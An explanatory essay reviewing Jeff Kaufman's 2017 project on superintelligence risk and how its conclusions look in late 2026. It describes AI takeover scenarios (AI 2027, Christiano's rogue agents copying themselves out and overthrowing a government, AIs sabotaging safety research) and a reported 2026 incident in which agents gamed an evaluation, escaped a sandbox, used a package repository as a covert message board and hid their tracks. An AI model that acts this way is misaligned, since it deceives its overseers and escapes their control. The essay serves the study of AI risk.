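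Kaufman found that even people who were worried about AI did not agree on an example of catastrophe. They expected things to go wrong in very different ways, and their views on the outcome ranged from "overwhelmingly likely to go badly" to "overwhelmingly likely to go well".

### Later attempts at a concrete story

The best-known attempt to provide one is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Eli Lifland, one of its main writers, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (Filan 2026) that many people talked about AI takeover but were "not really gaming out what that would actually look like". Kaufman had made much the same complaint nine years earlier.

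In the story, AI systems come close to fully automating coding at a leading American company in early 2027, and China steals the company's model. The systems speed up research on their own successors and reach superintelligence within about a year. Staff see signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In the ending the writers thought more likely, the company keeps racing. The AIs build successors that share their goals, people come to rely on them for almost everything, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon. In the other ending, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and gets lucky.

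This scenario answers the "why would you" questions much better than Turry does. The company improves its systems because they are useful, and it does not stop, because China is only a few months behind.

Lifland accepted that many of the details were unlikely. He recalled giving the AIs' particular goals in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. But he thought a story could also be too normal. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of some very strange event. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will never include such an event, even though the chance of at least one in five years is about 84%.

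The writers also tried to write a good ending in which solving the safety problem took much longer than a few months, but they had trouble making the geopolitics realistic. Working through the details showed them which hopes were hard to defend, so the exercise was useful to them for more than persuasion.

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the scenario effective fiction but poor forecasting. He thought it never explained how each system leads to the next, more powerful one. He also compared it to the "Linda" problem. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people judge a detailed description of a woman more likely to be true than a vaguer one, even though the vaguer one is true whenever the detailed one is. A vivid scenario would then risk persuading people too easily, the opposite of the problem with Kaufman's examples.

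Marcus then supposed that the story needed eight independent events, each with a 5% chance, which puts the chance of all eight at about 4 in 100 billion. But this is the chance of one particular story, and the same calculation would make any detailed account of the next ten years look very unlikely. The risk of catastrophe depends on all the ways it could happen, including ones nobody has written down. The events are also not independent, since a company that automates its research will find the later steps easier.

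Marcus was also wrong to be so confident that the scenario was too early by years, if not decades. According to *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026), AI was already speeding up AI research in November 2026 by as much as the scenario had predicted for about March 2027. This supports the scenario's early steps, but it does not show that AIs will want to take over or that they could.

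Other writers have tried to base their examples more closely on things that exist. 80,000 Hours, the source of the cancer drug example, later adapted a takeover story about an AI called Sable and made the AI more like a scaled-up version of current language models. Another option is to use historical examples. Hernán Cortés defeated the much larger Aztec Empire with a small force and local allies, and the computer worm Stuxnet wrecked Iranian centrifuges while feeding their operators false readings. These cases show that a small force can defeat a large one and that software can hide what it is doing. But people chose the goals in both cases, so they aren't evidence that an AI would develop harmful goals of its own.

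By November 2026 Christiano was giving a concrete scenario himself. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, and that the risk of an AI takeover in that time was closer to 10% than to 1%. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises how a rogue group of AI agents might gain control of the company that made it and copy itself outside it. Billions of copies would then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government.

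Häggström compares the beginning to a real event in July 2026, when OpenAI's internal agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to find out how an evaluation graded them. The agents went after the measure instead of the task, which is close to what Christiano's comment had described in 2017. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. By 2026, though, Christiano could point to an incident that made the first step much harder to call silly.

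Kaufman's questions still apply to the later steps. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, asks why armed forces would give AI enough control to defeat them. As a US Army company commander, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they controlled the internet and the power grid. The usual answer is that competition with other countries would push armies to hand over control. Steckler doubts they could do it quickly, since some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s and the country's nuclear command system used floppy disks until 2019. His objection is strong against a military takeover within a year, but weaker against a takeover that follows decades of gradual automation or relies on a bioweapon.

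## What did he conclude, and how have his conclusions been received?

Kaufman ended the project undecided. "I'm not convinced that AI risk should be highly prioritized," he wrote in *Superintelligence Risk Project: Conclusion* on 15 September 2017, but he wasn't convinced of the opposite either. Researchers who should have had a good sense of the field disagreed enormously about how capable ML systems were, how capable they would soon become and how much anyone could influence their development. He thought someone could understand these questions better, but only with much deeper knowledge of ML than he had.

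He did reach some narrower opinions. He thought AGI was still pretty far away, both in years and in the technical work remaining. He also thought it was useful to have some people working on AI safety, though he couldn't say how many. Much of what people proposed made sense to him even without a high probability of disaster, as long as disaster was likely enough to be worth trying to prevent.

That reasoning can justify having a small field, but it doesn't show whether one more donor or programmer should choose AI safety over malaria nets. To answer that, Kaufman would have needed some idea of how much one extra person reduces the risk, and he didn't get one from any of his interviews.

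### Dewey's argument for theory

Kaufman assessed two kinds of technical work. For MIRI's research on highly reliable agent design, he relied on Dewey's argument that designers must understand good reasoning before they build an advanced AI, because even minor mistakes could be catastrophic and impossible to correct.

Engineers make minor mistakes in aircraft and software all the time, and they find most of them by testing. Dewey's conclusion follows only if the designers of an advanced AI would not have the chance to find their mistakes this way. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually, with people correcting each version, can agree that the theory is poor and still reject the conclusion.

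Even if designers need a satisfying description of good reasoning, the argument also doesn't show that a small group of theorists can find one before anybody has built an advanced system. Their progress is also hard to check, because Dewey does not tie the work to any particular failure that an experimenter could try to reproduce.

This was roughly the ML researchers' objection. They did not believe that such theory could make progress without grounding in real systems. Kaufman had a similar prejudice, because his experience with academic computer science papers had left him very sceptical that theory could advance an engineering field, except by consolidating what people already knew. He found both Dewey's post and Open Philanthropy's 2016 write-up of its grant to MIRI reasonable, and neither left him optimistic about the approach.

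Kaufman's view of theory is too strong as a general rule. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved how much information a noisy channel can carry reliably, and engineers then spent decades designing codes that came close to his limit. But Shannon was working on telephone and radio systems that already existed, so his success is weaker support for theorists trying to describe a machine that nobody has built.

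### Safety research if AGI is near, and if it is far

Kaufman was more favourable to the other approach, which he called "differential progress". Researchers look for improvements to ordinary ML that are likely to make it safer. His examples included the work on learning a reward function from people, visualisations of how a neural network represents concepts, such as Google's DeepDream, and better explanations of why a system made a particular decision.

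If human-level AI was only a few breakthroughs or hardware improvements away, he thought this work was directly relevant and very important. If it was further off, he found the case "more complex and somewhat weaker".

The first argument in the distant case was that early work lays the groundwork for later work. On the other hand, safety research gets easier as hardware and the rest of AI improve, and people who wait are less likely to spend years on work that turns out not to apply. Kaufman wasn't sure which side was stronger, but his conversations with researchers made him lean towards waiting.

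He gave more weight to field building. If safety became extremely important one day, it would help to already have trained researchers, a culture of doing the work well and a sense that it was a reasonable academic career. Building these in advance would normally take a lot of resources, but it would take fewer here because making current systems safer was generally good ML work anyway. He also granted that forecasting is hard and that people might get little warning before weak systems became extremely capable, which he saw as a reason to always have somebody working on the problem.

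Kaufman should have given that last argument more attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of safety research in 2017 was worth 1 unit if AGI was far off and 20 units if it was near, and that there was a 10% chance it was near. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 units, of which 2 come from the unlikely case that AGI was near. Someone could therefore agree with Kaufman that AGI was probably distant and still think that most of the research's value came from the chance that it was near. Kaufman considered the two cases separately, but his final view, that most of the current value was in field building, is based almost entirely on the case where AGI was distant.

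### The warning from cryonics and nanotechnology

Kaufman's strongest practical worry was that ML researchers would come to think of safety as something their field did not do. He took this from Open Philanthropy's notes on how new fields grow, which he discussed in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II*. A section of the notes covered two failures, cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them) and molecular nanotechnology (a proposal to build things atom by atom with tiny machines).

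Kaufman concluded that it is dangerous to popularise a field heavily before it has had any scientific success. Scientists in neighbouring areas, such as cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living tissue, start to define themselves against it. The new field then lacks people who could do substantial technical work, so it makes very little progress. He suspected that researchers also avoid topics near the field's edges for fear of being associated with it.

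In 2017, he thought superintelligence risk was on the verge of this and could go either way. The subject already had a bestselling book and a celebrity, Elon Musk, whose recent comments on AI had annoyed some of the researchers Kaufman spoke to. Dewey had compared how MIRI's style of research and work on ordinary ML systems would affect the field's growth, and Kaufman tentatively thought Dewey should have taken the point further. Kaufman thought it would be much better for AI safety to develop mainly as a field within ML.

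Two failed fields, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, are not much evidence. They may have made little progress mainly because they were extremely difficult, and scientists may have objected to the claims more than to the publicity. Enthusiasts also popularised space travel long before anyone reached orbit, and rocketry still did well. But Kaufman had some direct evidence, since one researcher's low opinion of Yudkowsky extended to everything connected with him.

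For these reasons, he favoured "slow consistent field growth", in which the people best suited to the work would take it up. Rapid recruitment would bring in people before there was much for them to do and might provoke the hostility he feared. Steady growth would maintain a community of competent researchers until the work became easier and existing ML researchers found it more compelling.

How slowly the field should grow depends on when AGI arrives. A field of 100 people that grows by 10% a year has about 236 after nine years, while one that grows by 30% has about 1,060. The difference matters a great deal if those nine years are most of the time available, but little if AGI is forty years away, because the slower field has time to speed up later.

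### A small reception, and a change of mind

The project drew a small but expert response, mostly in comments while Kaufman was still working. In his last update he recommended seven comments by five people. They are identified only by first name, but at least four appear to have worked on AI safety. One of the comments was Amodei's reply to the interview with Wiedenbeck. None of the seven seems to have come from an ML researcher who doubted the value of safety work, so Kaufman's readers could see people answer the sceptics more often than they could see the sceptics respond.

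Garfinkel (2018) was similarly cautious in *How sure are we about this AI stuff*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in London, where he argued for "measured skepticism". He accepted that AI might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and asked how that should affect people's decisions now. Only about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants were going to AI risk at the time. Career advice had shifted toward AI risk faster than funding had, so Kaufman's question about where people should work was more pressing than the question of where money should go.

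Kaufman's index of posts on AI risk has nothing between his conclusion in September 2017 and *Personal AI Planning* in November 2024. He has since written *Reviewing my 2017 AI Risk Project*, which he links from *Looking into AI Risk*, the post that began the project.

On 5 December 2026 Kaufman published *Why I'm Scared About AI*, which begins "I'm pretty scared about AI". He writes that nobody should be confident of a good outcome. He compares AI companies to people who have strapped everyone into an unfinished aeroplane and are accelerating towards the edge of a canyon. They might finish it in time, but he wants them to brake and build it carefully.

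Much of his alarm comes from the attack on Hugging Face that summer. The OpenAI agents used a package repository, a site for sharing software, as a message board. They broke out of an environment meant to keep them off the internet and tried to hide what they had done. Nobody was hurt, and Kaufman was worried less by the direct damage than by what the attack revealed about the models' alignment and about their developers, who had not been watching closely enough to notice.

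Both his level of concern and his proposed remedy have changed. In 2017 he compared two kinds of technical research and asked how many people should do them. By 2026 he was asking companies to slow down, an option his 2017 conclusion did not discuss.

### How his main claims look in late 2026

Kaufman never put a number on "pretty far from AGI", so nobody can check exactly how accurate the claim was. Several people who know the field well now think AGI is close. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, thought "powerful AI" might arrive within one to two years. He expected that by about 2027 a single cluster of computers could run millions of copies of an AI, each working at superhuman speed. He compared such a system to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, and thought this country would have a fairly good chance of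 taking over the world if it chose to.

Others expect a longer wait. In Patel's (2026) *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, the more sceptical of the two guests, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation. But Erdil also gives around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. This is twice the 10% threshold in Kaufman's technical distance hypothesis, and it covers little more than two years instead of ten.

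If AGI arrives between 2027 and 2040, that will be ten to twenty-three years after Kaufman's conclusion, which a reasonable person might still call "pretty far" in time. His judgement about technical work looks worse. The leading systems of 2026 are deep neural networks that developed from those of 2017, using far more data and computing power. They did need new ideas, but Google researchers had published one of the most important, the transformer network design used in modern language models, two weeks before Kaufman started his project.

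"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" is a clear test of the concern that early safety research would not apply to later systems. Its method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was first used on Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, a very different kind of system. Wiedenbeck and Littman had both doubted that anyone could do useful work so early, and in this case they were wrong about how widely a technique could apply.

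It is harder to say how much this improved safety. RLHF made language models much more useful to customers, so companies had a commercial reason to develop it and might have done so a few years later without help from people worried about catastrophe. RLHF also hasn't solved the original problem. Christiano, one of its inventors, told Patel in November 2026 that no single current approach had a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. He thought better graders and fixes for reward hacking would help for the next few generations of models. He hoped that after that, the AIs themselves would find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

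Kaufman's claim that safety work would be more efficient later has held up in one respect. Researchers in 2026 can study agents that deceive and break rules, while Amodei and his co-authors had to imagine a cleaning robot, so an hour of work probably teaches researchers more now than it did then. But the benefit of waiting depends on having enough time afterwards, and Kaufman now writes that there "may" be very little time left to influence the future. Some research also has to happen in sequence. If each experiment depends on the results of the one before, a thousand people who start in 2026 cannot do in one year everything that a hundred could have done in ten.

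### An unfinished bet

Kaufman put money on one prediction. In July 2017 he made a bet with "Dave", presumably his housemate David Chudzicki, on whether driverless cars would arrive within ten years. The odds were 1:9, so one person staked nine dollars for every dollar they could win, and would come out ahead on average only if their chance of winning was above 90%. *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* gives the odds and the period but not who took which side.

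The bet runs until July 2027, and the result may depend on what counts as having driverless cars. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on autonomous driving from 2017 to 2022, said in October 2025 that self-driving cars were "nowhere near done still". *At least an equal level of data efficiency*, an EA Forum post, quotes him as saying that the deployments were pretty minimal and that even Waymo, Google's sister company, had very few cars. Those cars would settle a bet on whether driverless cars exist, but not one on whether most people can use them.

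### Getting the two sides to talk

The hardest part of the project for Kaufman was how much very smart researchers could disagree, "with people confidently asserting things other people think are absurd". He suggested bringing people with different views together so they could understand each other faster.

The 2016 survey of ML researchers suggests that many of them did not know how much they disagreed. Their forecasts of human-level AI varied widely, as AI Impacts pointed out, yet more than half guessed that their own view differed "not much" from the typical researcher's. The aggregate forecast was 30 years among those who had studied in Asia and 74 years among those who had studied in North America. So an ML researcher who told Kaufman what the field believed could easily have been describing the views of only a few colleagues.

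People who work on AI safety disagree too. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on 17 semi-structured interviews about what the safety community believed about the risk and what to do about it. Many respondents held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but this view met more opposition than the interviewer had expected. Many of the respondents' opinions existed only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations". Kaufman had the same difficulty in 2017, because most of the views he wanted to examine were not in print.

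Erdil's conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, was a small trial of Kaufman's suggestion. Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed on much more than he thought they would. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and both said the gap from Erdil's 20% was not huge, because either figure called for a serious plan. They found a second crux in how well future AIs would treat people whom they far outnumber and outthink, and whether it is reassuring that current AIs mostly seem nice. Kaufman had wanted to bring together people who were much further apart, so a conversation between Amodei and Littman would have been a closer test.
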